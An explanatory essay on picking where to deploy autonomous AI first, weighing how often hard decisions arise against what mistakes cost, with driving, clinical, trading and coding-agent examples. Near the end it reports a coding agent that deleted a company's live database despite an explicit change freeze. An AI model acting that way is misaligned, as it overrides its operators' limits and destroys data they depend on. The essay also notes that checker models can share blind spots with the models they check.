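# Choosing where to deploy autonomous AI first: how often hard decisions arise and what mistakes cost

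## What a developer chooses between

Some AI systems drive cars, sell shares or change a company's software without a person approving each step. A developer of such a system rarely releases it everywhere at once, so it must choose where to start. The options differ in two ways that matter for safety: how often the system will face decisions it is likely to get wrong, and how much harm a wrong decision does.

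Developers in four fields have faced this choice. Self-driving vehicles automate steering, braking and the rest of a driver's moment-to-moment work. Clinical AI automates judgements about patients, such as whether a photograph of the eye shows disease. Algorithmic trading automates decisions about what to buy or sell, when, and at what price. Language-model agents, programs built on text-generating models such as Claude or GPT, automate work that people do at a computer, especially writing and testing software.

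### The terms

A *deployment setting* is the place, task, users and conditions in which a developer lets a system act. For a program that handles refund claims for an online shop, the setting might be claims under $50 from the shop's British customers. A system is *autonomous* if it acts without a person approving each decision first. The refund program is autonomous if it sends the money before any employee has seen the claim, but not if it drafts refunds for a clerk to approve, however capable it is.

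A *hard decision* is one that the system is much more likely to get wrong than its routine decisions. For the refund program, that might be a claim for a damaged gift that someone else bought, partly with a voucher. Hardness depends on the system, not on what people find difficult. A clerk may settle the voucher case in seconds but dread a twelve-page complaint that the program handles easily. A new version of the program can therefore change which decisions are hard, even if nothing at the shop has changed.

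The *hard-decision rate* is the number of hard decisions per unit of work. If 12 claims in every 1,000 resemble the voucher case, the rate is 12 per 1,000 claims. A *routine error* is a mistake on a decision that is not hard, such as misreading the date on an ordinary receipt. A *handover* means passing a decision to a person, or stopping safely until a person answers. For example, the program might freeze the voucher claim and put it in a clerk's queue.

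*Error cost* is the total harm from one mistake, to whoever bears it, after any correction. If the program wrongly refuses a $40 refund and a clerk reverses the refusal a week later, the error cost is the customer's wait, the clerk's time and any goodwill the shop loses. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical work on when firms replace people with AI, uses a broader notion of failure cost that includes the size of the loss, how visible the error is, how much of the responsibility falls on the organisation, and the probability of failure. It is better to leave probability out of error cost, because a developer who includes it can't tell a setting where mistakes are common from one where they are severe.

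### Four combinations

Each of the two quantities can be high or low, which gives four kinds of setting.

| | Mistakes are cheap | Mistakes are costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard decisions are rare** | An email filter removes spam | A pharmacy machine refills repeat prescriptions |
| **Hard decisions are frequent** | A music service picks the next song | A program decides which emergency callers get an ambulance first |

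Other things being equal, a developer would start with a setting like the spam filter's and leave the ambulances until last. The music service and the pharmacy are harder to rank because neither is better on both the frequency of hard decisions and the harm done by mistakes. Suppose the music service plays a song the listener doesn't want 30 times in 100, and each time the listener only has to press skip. The pharmacy machine might meet one dangerous refill in 50,000, for a patient who has since started a second drug that reacts with the first, but approving it could put the patient in hospital. To rank the two settings, the developer needs to estimate both frequency and harm, and compare them using a common measure such as expected loss (number of decisions times chance of error times harm per error). It might also set a loss ceiling, which limits the worst harm it will allow.

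The two settings also differ in how soon the developer learns that something is wrong. The music service collects thousands of skips on its first day. The pharmacy machine may run for months before its first bad refill, and even then nobody may connect the resulting hospital admission with the machine. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that some organisations come to trust a system by watching its results in use. This works well when feedback comes quickly, but badly when failures go unnoticed or a single bad output is catastrophic, and both are true of the pharmacy.

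Small mistakes can also do a lot of harm when they are frequent. A program that underpays each refund by $2 does little damage to any one customer, but over a million refunds it underpays customers by $2 million. If the program hands every hard claim to clerks and hard claims are common, the clerks can end up with more than they can handle.

### Dhar's map of predictability and cost

The best-known attempt to put the two quantities on one chart is the Decision Automation Map, which Vasant Dhar published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. Dhar is a data scientist at New York University who had built machine-learning systems for trading. The map's horizontal axis is predictability, from "random" to "sure thing", and its vertical axis is cost per error. The NYU Center for Data Science, where Dhar teaches, describes the horizontal axis as how often things go wrong and the vertical axis as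 how bad it is when they do.

An upward-sloping line, the "automation frontier", crosses the chart. Tasks below and to the right of it are fit for machines, while tasks above and to the left should stay with people. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) gives spam filtering and bidding for display advertisements as tasks that firms automated long ago, since neither needs much accuracy and errors matter little. To see why the line slopes upward, suppose a developer will tolerate an average of one dollar of harm per decision. If a system is right half the time, its mistakes may cost up to $2 each. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit is $100, and at 99.9999 per cent it is $1 million.

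Dhar put high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at the low end of both axes. *Data Science Visionary Convinces on Transformative Power of Artificial Intelligence*, the software company Numerix's account of his October 2017 talk, places it there alongside short-term and long-term investing. Markets are noisy, and no amount of data can predict a surprise from a central bank. In a December 2025 podcast interview, Dhar told Gerry Baker of *The Wall Street Journal* that his own high-frequency program had been right on only 51 or 52 per cent of its trades.

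That was enough because there were so many trades. Ignoring trading fees, a trader who makes 10,000 independent bets of equal size, each with a 51 per cent chance of winning, can expect 5,100 wins with a standard deviation of about 50, and so ends up behind only about one time in 44. The calculation fails if the bets are not independent, since a fault that spoils every trade at once does not average out. Fast trading also yields a great deal of data for a machine to learn from, as Dhar noted in NYU Stern's *Should You Trust Your Money to a Robot?* in 2015.

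Dhar placed driverless cars at the other end of both axes. He rated them close to a "sure thing" because of the technology and physics involved, but an accident can kill. He told Baker they were 99.999999 per cent accurate, which is best read as a figure of speech. He put health care at 75 to 80 per cent, with a high cost of error because a missed cancer may be fatal. Predicting which patients will develop diabetes belongs in the same region if its accuracy is typical of the field. It would then be far more predictable than the market but far less predictable than driving, and a mistake can leave a patient untreated. By the map's logic, people should keep doing such a task, or at least supervise it.

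A task's position on the map can change. Better data and algorithms move it to the right, as Numerix reports, and changes in regulation can move it up or down. Driving shows how quickly a position can become outdated. In June 2025, Hasan and colleagues still described driving as a case where "even modest residual inaccuracies render full automation impractical", although driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in several American cities. In his book *Thinking with Machines*, published later that year, Dhar redraws the map as a "trust heatmap" and keeps the frontier. According to Acronym's newsletter *BTS*, he acknowledges in the book that 2025 may come to look like an inflection point for driverless cars.

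### Predictable on average

Dhar's horizontal axis is an average over all the decisions in a task. The hard-decision rate is a different quantity, and a setting can do well on one and badly on the other. Write *h* for the share of decisions that are hard, *r* for the chance of error on a routine decision and *q* for the chance of error on a hard one. The average error rate is then

(1 − *h*) × *r* + *h* × *q*.

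Very different settings can produce the same number of mistakes. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 decisions. The first has a 1 per cent chance of error on every decision, so it makes about 100 mistakes, spread evenly. The second faces 9,900 routine decisions, on which it errs 0.5 per cent of the time, and 100 hard ones, on which it errs half the time. It also makes about 100 mistakes, but about half of them fall on the hard decisions, which are only 1 per cent of the total. If the hard decisions are the ones where people get hurt, the second setting is much more dangerous, even though the average error rate is about the same in both.

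Dhar's high-frequency trading program was wrong on almost half its trades, yet nearly all of those were routine errors, since no trade was much harder for it than the next. A setting can therefore have both low predictability and a low hard-decision rate. Driving is closer to the reverse. If Dhar's figure of one error in 100 million judgements is taken literally, a driverless car making ten judgements a second would err about once every 2,800 hours, or roughly every 80,000 miles at 30 miles an hour. Whether that is tolerable depends almost entirely on which judgement fails. The car may take a parked van to be slightly longer than it is, or it may miss a child stepping out from behind the van. Similarly, the combat drone in Dhar's example is highly reliable but might still mistake a hospital for an arms depot.

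Average accuracy also changes little when a system moves to a new setting. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is hard and the system gets a tenth of the hard ones wrong. Moving it to roads with twice as many hard decisions would lower its average accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points but double its mistakes on hard decisions.

New conditions may make hard decisions harder as well as more common. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when to automate a task and when to send it to a person, includes a system whose reliability drifts. When the system degrades, the same confidence score means a higher chance of error, and the extra loss is greatest on the items that were already riskiest. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding, though it fits the common observation that edge cases fail first when conditions change. If this assumption holds, an accuracy figure from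 one setting is least reliable in another for the decisions that matter most.

### The MIT matrix of ambiguity and risk

Ten years after Dhar's map, the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR) published a similar scheme for companies that use AI agents. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill, Haskamp and vom Brocke, June 2026) draws on about thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies. One axis of the scheme is risk, the consequences of a wrong decision, including how hard it is to reverse. The other is ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer. The examples come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty agents at work in early 2026.

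*Routine* decisions are low in both ambiguity and risk, and the advice is to automate them. At One New Zealand, an agent turns marketers' requests into database queries that select groups of customers, which cut the time for that job by 60 per cent. *Consequential* decisions have clear answers, but mistakes can do serious harm. Here the company lets agents take actions such as upgrading a customer's plan, within guardrails, but they must never get a price wrong. *Exploratory* decisions are ambiguous, but mistakes do little harm. An example is coming up with ideas for an advertising campaign, which staff then sift. *Strategic* decisions are both ambiguous and risky. For example, an agent recommends how to manage power use across the phone network, and people decide.

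The risk axis is close to Dhar's cost per error, but ambiguity differs from both predictability and hardness. A stop sign half hidden by a branch is unambiguous because it has only one correct reading, yet a driving system may still miss it. An advertising slogan has hundreds of acceptable answers, and a language model may seldom produce a bad one. A developer who used ambiguity to estimate how often hard decisions arise would misjudge both tasks.

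The matrix's labels can also overstate autonomy. In its model case of a decision to "automate", marketing teams at One New Zealand still review the customer groups before a campaign starts. The evidence for the matrix is thin, consisting of executives' statements and one company's experience, described using material the company had approved. It includes no error rates for the four types of decision. The matrix is a reasonable way to sort decisions, but the evidence doesn't show whether companies that sorted them this way made fewer or less damaging mistakes.

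Dhar's map covers whole tasks and the MIT matrix covers types of decision, but the degree of automation can vary within a single task or type of decision. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) treats that degree as an adjustable setting. Replacing human oversight with automation saves money but makes a failure more likely to end in harm. A policy is on the paper's "efficient frontier" if no alternative costs less without increasing expected harm, or reduces expected harm without costing more. The frontier's shape differs between content moderation, autonomous vehicles and clinical tools because oversight costs different amounts in each.

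*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) compares algorithms with doctors on individual cases, using the example of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that doctors diagnose from photographs of the eye. The usual approach is to total the errors that the algorithm and the doctors each make across all patients, then choose whichever makes fewer. If society counts an algorithm's error as, say, five times worse than a doctor's, that approach will often favour the doctors for every patient. Yet on a photograph where the algorithm errs once in 1,000 times and doctors once in 100, the algorithm is still the better choice, at 5 weighted errors per 1,000 against 10. A developer who can recognise such photographs in advance can automate those cases first and leave the rest to doctors, instead of automating the whole clinic or none of it.

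## Counting how often hard decisions arise

Before a system has worked alone in a setting, a developer has no record of its mistakes there and must instead count the situations in which mistakes are likely. That takes five steps: choose the unit of work, list the kinds of decision, mark the ones that are hard for this system, count how often those arise, and give a range for the result.

### Making the count

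Vehicle developers usually count hard decisions per mile, which makes slow streets look harder than fast ones even when the hourly rate is the same. Suppose a car faces six hard decisions an hour both in a city centre, where it averages 10 miles an hour, and in a suburb, where it averages 40. The rate is then 600 per 1,000 miles in the centre and 150 in the suburb. Counting per unit of service, such as per taxi trip, per patient or per finished task, usually makes settings easier to compare.

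A rate also doesn't show the total number of incidents, which can rise while the rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts incidents involving injury or property damage at about 9.4 per million miles for American autonomous vehicles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Mileage grew about 3.3-fold, so the number of incidents nearly doubled.

A developer can list the kinds of decision by combining features of the work. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) does this for city driving. An unprotected left turn at a three-way junction is one kind with oncoming traffic and another without it, and each splits again depending on whether pedestrians are present. Three yes-or-no features give 8 kinds and 20 give more than a million, though some combinations are impossible. Comparing the list with recorded drives shows which combinations are missing from the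 recordings. *SCOUT* (2025) draws on conflicts, such as running off the road or turning across traffic, that people got into during SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. That list is much shorter, but it may omit mistakes that only a machine would make.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes two gaps that can make such a list incomplete. The recorded driving may not cover the whole operational design domain (the written conditions in which the system is designed to work), for example because it contains no snow. Or the recordings may contain snow but the list has no category for it, in which case recording more driving won't help.

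Identifying which kinds of decision are hard for a system requires testing it on each kind. Asking experienced drivers what they find difficult would give the wrong answer. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, treats an "edge case" as anything under-represented in the system's training data, however common it is in the world. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he gives the example of high-visibility vests, which a car may recognize poorly if its training data excluded construction zones. Combinations of ordinary things can also be hard. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole, but the car should wait for the worker to turn the sign round.

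A developer might run the system on examples of each kind of decision and classify a kind as hard if the system errs on it at least ten times as often as on routine decisions. A small number of trials cannot rule out a high error rate. If the system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 per cent confidence), which is 10 per cent after 30 trials and 1 per cent after 300. The developer also has to repeat the trials for each new version of the system.

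Logs of people doing the work can exist before the system has ever been to a place, so a developer can use them to count hard decisions there in advance. Cruise's *human ridehail crash rate benchmark* found 64.9 crashes per million miles in 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco, recorded by fleets that two university transport institutes studied. It counted crashes rather than hard decisions, but a developer could search similar logs for blocked lanes or hand-held stop signs. Such logs show the situations that human drivers got into, and a more cautious machine may get into different ones. Supervised runs, in which an employee watches the system and can take over, avoid this problem but cost more.

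The range matters most when the count is small. If the developer finds 12 hard claims in 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 21 per 1,000. If the developer checks 10,000 claims and finds 120, the range narrows to about 10 to 14 per 1,000. Both ranges assume that the events are independent. If one burst water main blocks fifty cars, the log will contain fifty hard decisions, but the developer will have learned about only one cause, so the range should be much wider.

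### San Francisco against Phoenix

In 2017 Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit, published counts from its cars to explain why it tested in San Francisco. The first two rows below show two of those counts, as reported in Government Technology's *SF Traffic May Actually Benefit Self-Driving Car Testing*. The third row comes from crash reports and mileage estimates for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

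| Event | San Francisco | Phoenix area | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes per 1,000 autonomous miles (Cruise, 2017) | 772 | 143 | 5.4 |
| Passes in the opposing lane per 1,000 autonomous miles (Cruise, 2017) | 422 | 17 | 24.8 |
| Crashes per million driverless miles (Waymo, June 2025 to April 2026) | 7.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

San Francisco is about 5 times as demanding as Phoenix's suburbs when measured by lane changes, and about 25 times as demanding when measured by passes in the opposing lane. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, said his cars met challenging situations "up to 46 times more often" than cars tested elsewhere, DeBord reported in *GM is testing its autonomous cars*. "Up to" means that 46 is the highest ratio, not a typical one.

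None of these ratios is the ratio of hard-decision rates, because a frequent manoeuvre need not be a hard one. If one lane change in 500 and one opposing-lane pass in 20 are hard for the car, San Francisco has about 22.6 hard decisions of these two kinds per 1,000 miles and Phoenix about 1.1, a ratio of 20. If instead one lane change in 20 and one pass in 500 are hard, the figures become 39.4 and 7.2, a ratio of 5.5. The manoeuvre counts are the same in both calculations, so the developer can learn which ratio to use only by testing the system on each manoeuvre. Both calculations also assume that a lane change is equally likely to be hard in either city, and dense traffic may well make that assumption false.

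Encounters with fire engines and ambulances are also frequent but mostly not hard. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* compared about 60 run-ins between driverless cars and San Francisco's fire department in 2023 with more than 4 million miles of driving. That is less than one run-in per 60,000 miles, and the cars met emergency vehicles far more often than that. A developer who counted every such encounter as a hard decision would greatly overstate how often hard decisions arise.

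The crash ratio is closer to what a developer ultimately cares about, but chance alone could put it anywhere between about 2 and 3. Other drivers cause some of the crashes, and the mileage is an estimate. The paper divides Waymo's recent miles among cities by each city's share of all Waymo's driverless miles through the end of 2025, which understates driving in any city where the service has recently grown fast. Crashes can also be counted only after the system is on the road, too late to inform the decision to deploy it.

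### Proxies for the hard-decision rate

Developers can count situations from logs or maps alone, but they can't tell from the count which ones the system gets wrong. They therefore also use signals from the system or from the people around it.

One measure is how often the system asks for human help. In 2023 Cruise told reporters that its cars had a remote-assistance session every four to five miles and that helpers were involved 2 to 4 per cent of the time, Gizmodo reported. Cruise added that the cars often asked for help before they were certain to need it. A count of requests therefore includes many decisions that the car would have got right.

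Counting requests for help also leaves out the hard decisions that the system doesn't detect, which are the more dangerous ones. Koopman points out that machine learning tends to be over-confident in unfamiliar situations. A car that mistakes a hard situation for a routine one will not request help, so a low request rate can mean either that the setting is easy or that the system fails to detect the hard decisions. The same is true of a software agent that asks its user for clarification.

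A developer can estimate how many hard decisions a system fails to flag by reviewing a sample of the tasks on which it didn't ask for help. Suppose the system asks for help on 40 of 1,000 tasks, and reviewers judge that 25 of those were hard. They then check a random 200 of the other 960 tasks and find 3 more. At that rate, the system missed about 14 hard decisions, which brings the total to about 39 per 1,000. Because the sample contained only 3, the total could plausibly range from 28 to 66. Reviewing more of the unflagged tasks would narrow that range, but collecting more requests for help would not.

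Overrides, in which a supervisor takes control, can catch mistakes that the system doesn't notice. But how often they happen depends on how nervous the supervisor is, what the company's rules require and how good the software is that month. California makes companies report them for test cars as "disengagements". In the year to November 2017, Waymo had 0.18 per 1,000 miles and GM had 0.8, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Robot Cars Need Little Human Help as GM Makes Big Leap* (2018). GM tested on harder streets, so the gap might reflect the setting, the software or both. But GM's own rate had been about 18 a year earlier. That fall of more than twentyfold is much larger than the gap between the two companies, so most of the variation in the rate may have little to do with the streets.

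Override counts also omit any error the supervisor cannot see at the time, such as a software bug that shows up weeks later.

A developer can measure how often experts disagree before building a system, for example by having several doctors read the same archived photographs. But disagreement shows which cases are hard for people, and a program may make mistakes on different ones. Suppose doctors disagree on 80 of 1,000 eye photographs, and a program misreads 20, of which only 8 are among the 80. A developer who relied on disagreement to find the hard cases would miss 12 of the 20 errors and set aside 72 photographs that the program reads correctly. Disagreement is more useful for finding photographs that lack a reliable correct answer, because when doctors can't settle on a diagnosis, the developer can't be sure whether the program was wrong.

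### The help rates that companies keep private

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies that run driverless vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often their vehicles call on remote helpers, for example per mile or per trip, and in what share of sessions the helper's input changes the vehicle's plan. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, reports that none of the seven disclosed how often their vehicles call on helpers.

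Their replies differ in how much they explain. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Aurora's head of government relations, Interiano (2026), wrote only that the frequency "varies". Tesla answered most of the sub-questions individually but skipped this one, and claimed trade secrecy for whatever it had left out. Nuro cited confidentiality, security and privacy. Zoox described how its helpers work but gave no rate.

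Waymo and May Mobility objected to the number itself. Waymo wrote that it tracks requests by city and time of day, but that the raw total is "not material" to understanding how well the system drives. It said its cars may ask for help even when they can confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before a helper answers. Waymo added that the figures would let competitors see how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes constantly and that, without a standard definition, companies' numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading".

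These arguments are good reasons not to rank companies by raw requests, but weaker reasons to publish nothing. Waymo's point that some requests resolve themselves supports releasing the other figure Markey asked for, the share of sessions that change the car's plan. May Mobility's objection does not apply to comparing one company's rates in two cities if it uses the same software and definition in both. Waymo's breakdown by city is close to what an outsider would need to judge which cities are harder for its cars. Commercial secrecy is a more serious obstacle, though a company could give the figures to a regulator in confidence.

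Motional came closest to giving a rate. It reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. These shares do not show whether remote interactions became more or less frequent overall. The total would have fallen by almost nine-tenths if interactions for other reasons had stayed level, but it could also have stayed level while those other interactions rose more than ninefold.

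Markey's office argues that lawmakers, regulators and the public need to know how often vehicles use remote assistance to understand the risks. Without that figure, outsiders cannot check a company's claim that it started in an easier setting, and a city cannot tell whether its streets are among the hard ones. They may also lack the trip counts needed to calculate a rate. Waymo stopped publishing its San Francisco trip numbers in 2025, according to the *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* from SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance and is drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

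Help rates alone would not be enough to decide where to deploy autonomous AI first, since a car can ask for help and still make a mistake. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote helper gave it incorrect information.

### Kinds of decision nobody has seen yet

Every count so far covers only kinds of decision that have already turned up. A standard way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on it while trying to break the Enigma cipher (*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, 2022). The method divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the total number of observations. The reasoning is that an observation removed at random would be new to the remaining data only if it were the sole example of its kind.

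Suppose a shop sorts 5,000 refund claims into kinds, and 40 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next claim is of a new kind is then about 40 in 5,000, or 8 per 1,000. A cautious developer would treat all claims of new kinds as hard, because the system has had no practice on them, and add them to the 12 per 1,000 already counted as hard, for a total of 20 per 1,000. The true rate is probably lower, since the system will handle some new kinds without trouble.

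The answer depends heavily on how finely the developer divides the kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) covers wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing. In 1,533 short recordings, the researchers found 14 kinds when they sorted by activity, 44 when they added the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they added how vigorous the movement was. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They got a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that the problem is general. But a fine enough division would push almost any dataset towards 100 per cent, so the similarity is weak evidence for that conclusion. It makes more sense to split a kind only where the system's chance of error differs between the parts.

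The Good–Turing figure covers all unseen kinds together, but a developer may instead want to know how much data it needs to expect to see every kind above a certain frequency. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, treat this as the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets of cards you must buy to complete a set. A more detailed list of kinds takes more driving to complete. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing one particular kind that occurs once in 10,000 situations, a developer needs about 30,000 situations. For the same chance of seeing all of 100 such kinds, it needs about 76,000.

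Both methods assume that future work resembles the sample. A developer cannot use a count from Phoenix to estimate how many new kinds of hard decision will arise in Boston, and even in Phoenix the streets change. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) proposes tracking how often surprises occur, meaning events missing from the developer's description of the setting. Ordinary software faults do not count, so someone has to investigate each override and near miss before counting it. If surprises occur every hour in testing, the developer should expect them about every hour after launch. A rising rate may mean that the software has become worse or that the setting has changed. A falling rate shows improvement only if staff are still recording the surprises that did no harm.

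## Estimating what a mistake costs

The harm a mistake does depends partly on what happens afterward. A developer can assess it using five factors: how severe the harm is if nobody intervenes, whether anyone can undo it, how long the mistake goes unnoticed, how many copies of the system repeat it, and who bears the harm.

### The same mistake at three prices

Suppose an online storage company lets a program delete duplicate folders from customers' accounts, and the program mistakes a photographer's only copy of a couple's wedding pictures for a duplicate. If an automatic check blocks the deletion, a clerk spends a few minutes on it. If the check misses it but the photographer notices the next morning, the company restores the folder from a backup. If nobody notices until the backup has expired, the pictures are lost.

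| Who bears the cost | Blocked before deletion | Restored after a day | Never restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage company | $5 | $60 | $200 |
| Photographer | $0 | $240 | $3,000 |
| Couple | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Total | $5 | $300 | $8,200 |

The couple would have valued the pictures at $8,000. The photographer returns their $3,000 fee, which shifts part of the loss from them to him but leaves the total unchanged. A developer who added the fee to the $8,000 would count it twice.

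The program makes the same decision in every column, yet the most expensive outcome costs 1,640 times as much as the cheapest. Suppose that of every 100 such mistakes, the check blocks 90, the company restores the folder in 9, and the folder is permanently lost in 1. The average cost per mistake is then $113.50, of which $82 comes from the permanent loss. A better check that blocks 95, leaving 4 folders to restore and 1 still lost, would cut the average to $98.75. Keeping backups long enough to restore nine in ten of the folders now lost would cut it to $42.40.

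A backup helps only if someone notices the mistake before the backup expires. If the company keeps deleted folders for 30 days, but half of its photographers don't open an old wedding folder within that time, half of the unblocked deletions will be permanent. Delay also lets mistakes accumulate. A fault that causes 50 wrong deletions a day will cause 1,000 if nobody notices it for 20 days.

A program's mistake does more damage when many copies are running, because every copy shares it. A clerk who misunderstands how photographers name their folders damages only the accounts he handles, but a program with the same misunderstanding can damage accounts everywhere it runs. Speed adds to the damage. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

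A second AI model that checks the first one's decisions may have the same blind spots. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on automating software work, proposes a way to measure this:

ρ = (share of decisions that are wrong and pass the check) ÷ (error rate × checker's miss rate on planted errors).

If the program errs once in 100 decisions and the checker misses one planted error in 10, one mistake per 1,000 decisions would go undetected, assuming the two fail independently. But if the checker misses half of the program's own mistakes, one per 200 decisions goes undetected. ρ is then 5, meaning a developer who assumed independence would underestimate undetected mistakes by a factor of five.

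Indirect evidence suggests that models share blind spots. In an experiment that Ghanem cites, with 12 models and 224 programming problems, programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. Nobody has yet measured this effect across models that write, defend and test the same software, and Ghanem treats it as a hypothesis in that setting.

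### How carmakers grade a hazard

Medical-device regulators sort whole products by risk, whereas carmakers grade one hazard at a time, using three scales from ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very often). Controllability is how easily the people involved could still avoid the harm, from C0 (easily) to C3 (with difficulty or not at all).

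ISO 26262 rates a hazard on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can avoid the harm. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives a simple rule for combining the three ratings. If none of them is zero, their sum determines the safety grade. A total of 10 gives grade D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality control.

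Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied the scales in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One hazard is that the system steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane. They rated it for a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, with a driver who isn't paying attention. The car could hit a solid object beside the road, so severity is S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions, so exposure is E4. The driver is unlikely to react in time, so controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 10, which gives a grade of D.

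With an attentive driver, the worst grade for the same hazard is B. NHTSA's appendices to the study show why with a related hazard, in which the system switches itself off without warning. On the same kind of road, severity stays at S3 and exposure at E4, but controllability improves to C1 because the driver can usually prevent the crash.

Adding the scales roughly multiplies the quantities they represent, as adding logarithms does. A company can skip the standard's development process for a part already proven in use if the part's failure rate is within a set limit. That limit rises tenfold with each grade, from one incident per billion hours for grade D to 1,000 for grade A.

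Because exposure counts towards the total, a deadly hazard can get a low grade. NHTSA's appendices include the case of a lane-centring system that switches off on an undivided main road with pedestrians present. The car may hit a pedestrian (S3), but the situation is uncommon (E2) and an attentive driver can easily cope (C1). The total is 6, which calls for no special safety measures. This grade may be a sensible basis for allocating engineering effort, but it is a poor estimate of how much harm the mistake could do. A developer who has already counted how often hard decisions arise should use only severity and controllability from the standard, to avoid counting frequency twice.

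Driverless cars fit the scales badly because nobody is at the wheel. Becker and colleagues therefore rated controllability as C3 for every hazard in highly automated vehicles, and all five hazards came out at grade D. The method can still distinguish between individual situations. With the severities and exposures from the attentive-driver tables and controllability fixed at C3, losing lane control at low speed gets a B on a divided highway but a D on a local street with pedestrians, the same grade as on a fast highway. By this measure, keeping a driverless car slow lowers the grade only if the developer also keeps it away from pedestrians.

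*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a driverless car partly by whether it can reach a safe stop in time after a fault. The method compares what the designers claim the car can do in each place with what tests support. A car designed to pull onto the shoulder may have to stop in its lane on a bridge that has no shoulder. The developer should then run more tests, qualify its claim or exclude the bridge. Shinde and colleagues let each company set its own pass marks, so two developers could grade the same car differently.

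The standard also leaves out much of the harm a mistake can do. Schildbach notes that it counts injuries but not property damage. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), it covers malfunctions but not "the nominal performance" of a working system. A car whose sensors and computers all work but which misjudges a pedestrian's intentions falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448. Most hard decisions likewise test a working system's judgment, so a developer can use the ISO 26262 scales, but a good grade on them isn't evidence of how well a system makes hard decisions.

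Grading takes judgement, and AI models don't yet do it reliably. In *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for this task, the best of 18 model set-ups scored 0.261 out of 1 for the final grade, on a measure that weights all grades equally. A fixed set of rules scored 0.171, better than five of the set-ups.

### Five properties of an action

Ghanem's scheme for software work applies to actions, such as merging code or blocking a network address. It uses five properties:

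- *consequence*, the severity of the harm if the action is wrong;
- *reversibility*, whether and how quickly someone can undo it;
- *time pressure*, whether the decision must come before a competent person could review it;
- *verifiability*, whether a check exists that doesn't share the acting model's blind spots;
- *exposure to adversaries*, whether an attacker can shape the information the system acts on.

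Together they set the most autonomy that an action may have.

| Most autonomy allowed | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full: people learn of the action afterwards, if at all | Fast automatic undo, low consequence, independent check, little exposure to adversaries | Feeding random inputs to software in an isolated test |
| Bounded: the system acts within preset limits and a person can stop it | Undo or independent check available but no time for review, or only one condition for full autonomy missing | Blocking a suspicious address, with automatic expiry |
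| Approval: a person agrees to each action | High consequence or no undo, with time for review | Merging code that controls logins |
| Advice: a person decides and acts | No independent check, and either high consequence or exposure to adversaries | Interpreting odd readings that an attacker may have shaped |

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of the five because it "converts an error into a cost". His main example is a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The agent had no way to undo the deletion, but the company recovered the data from a snapshot.

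ISO 26262 has no scale for reversibility, which makes sense for a standard about injuries, since nobody can undo a death. Ghanem's scheme has no equivalent of ISO's exposure rating, so it shows how much freedom to allow for an action but not how much harm the action will do over a year. Neither scheme rates harm by who bears it.

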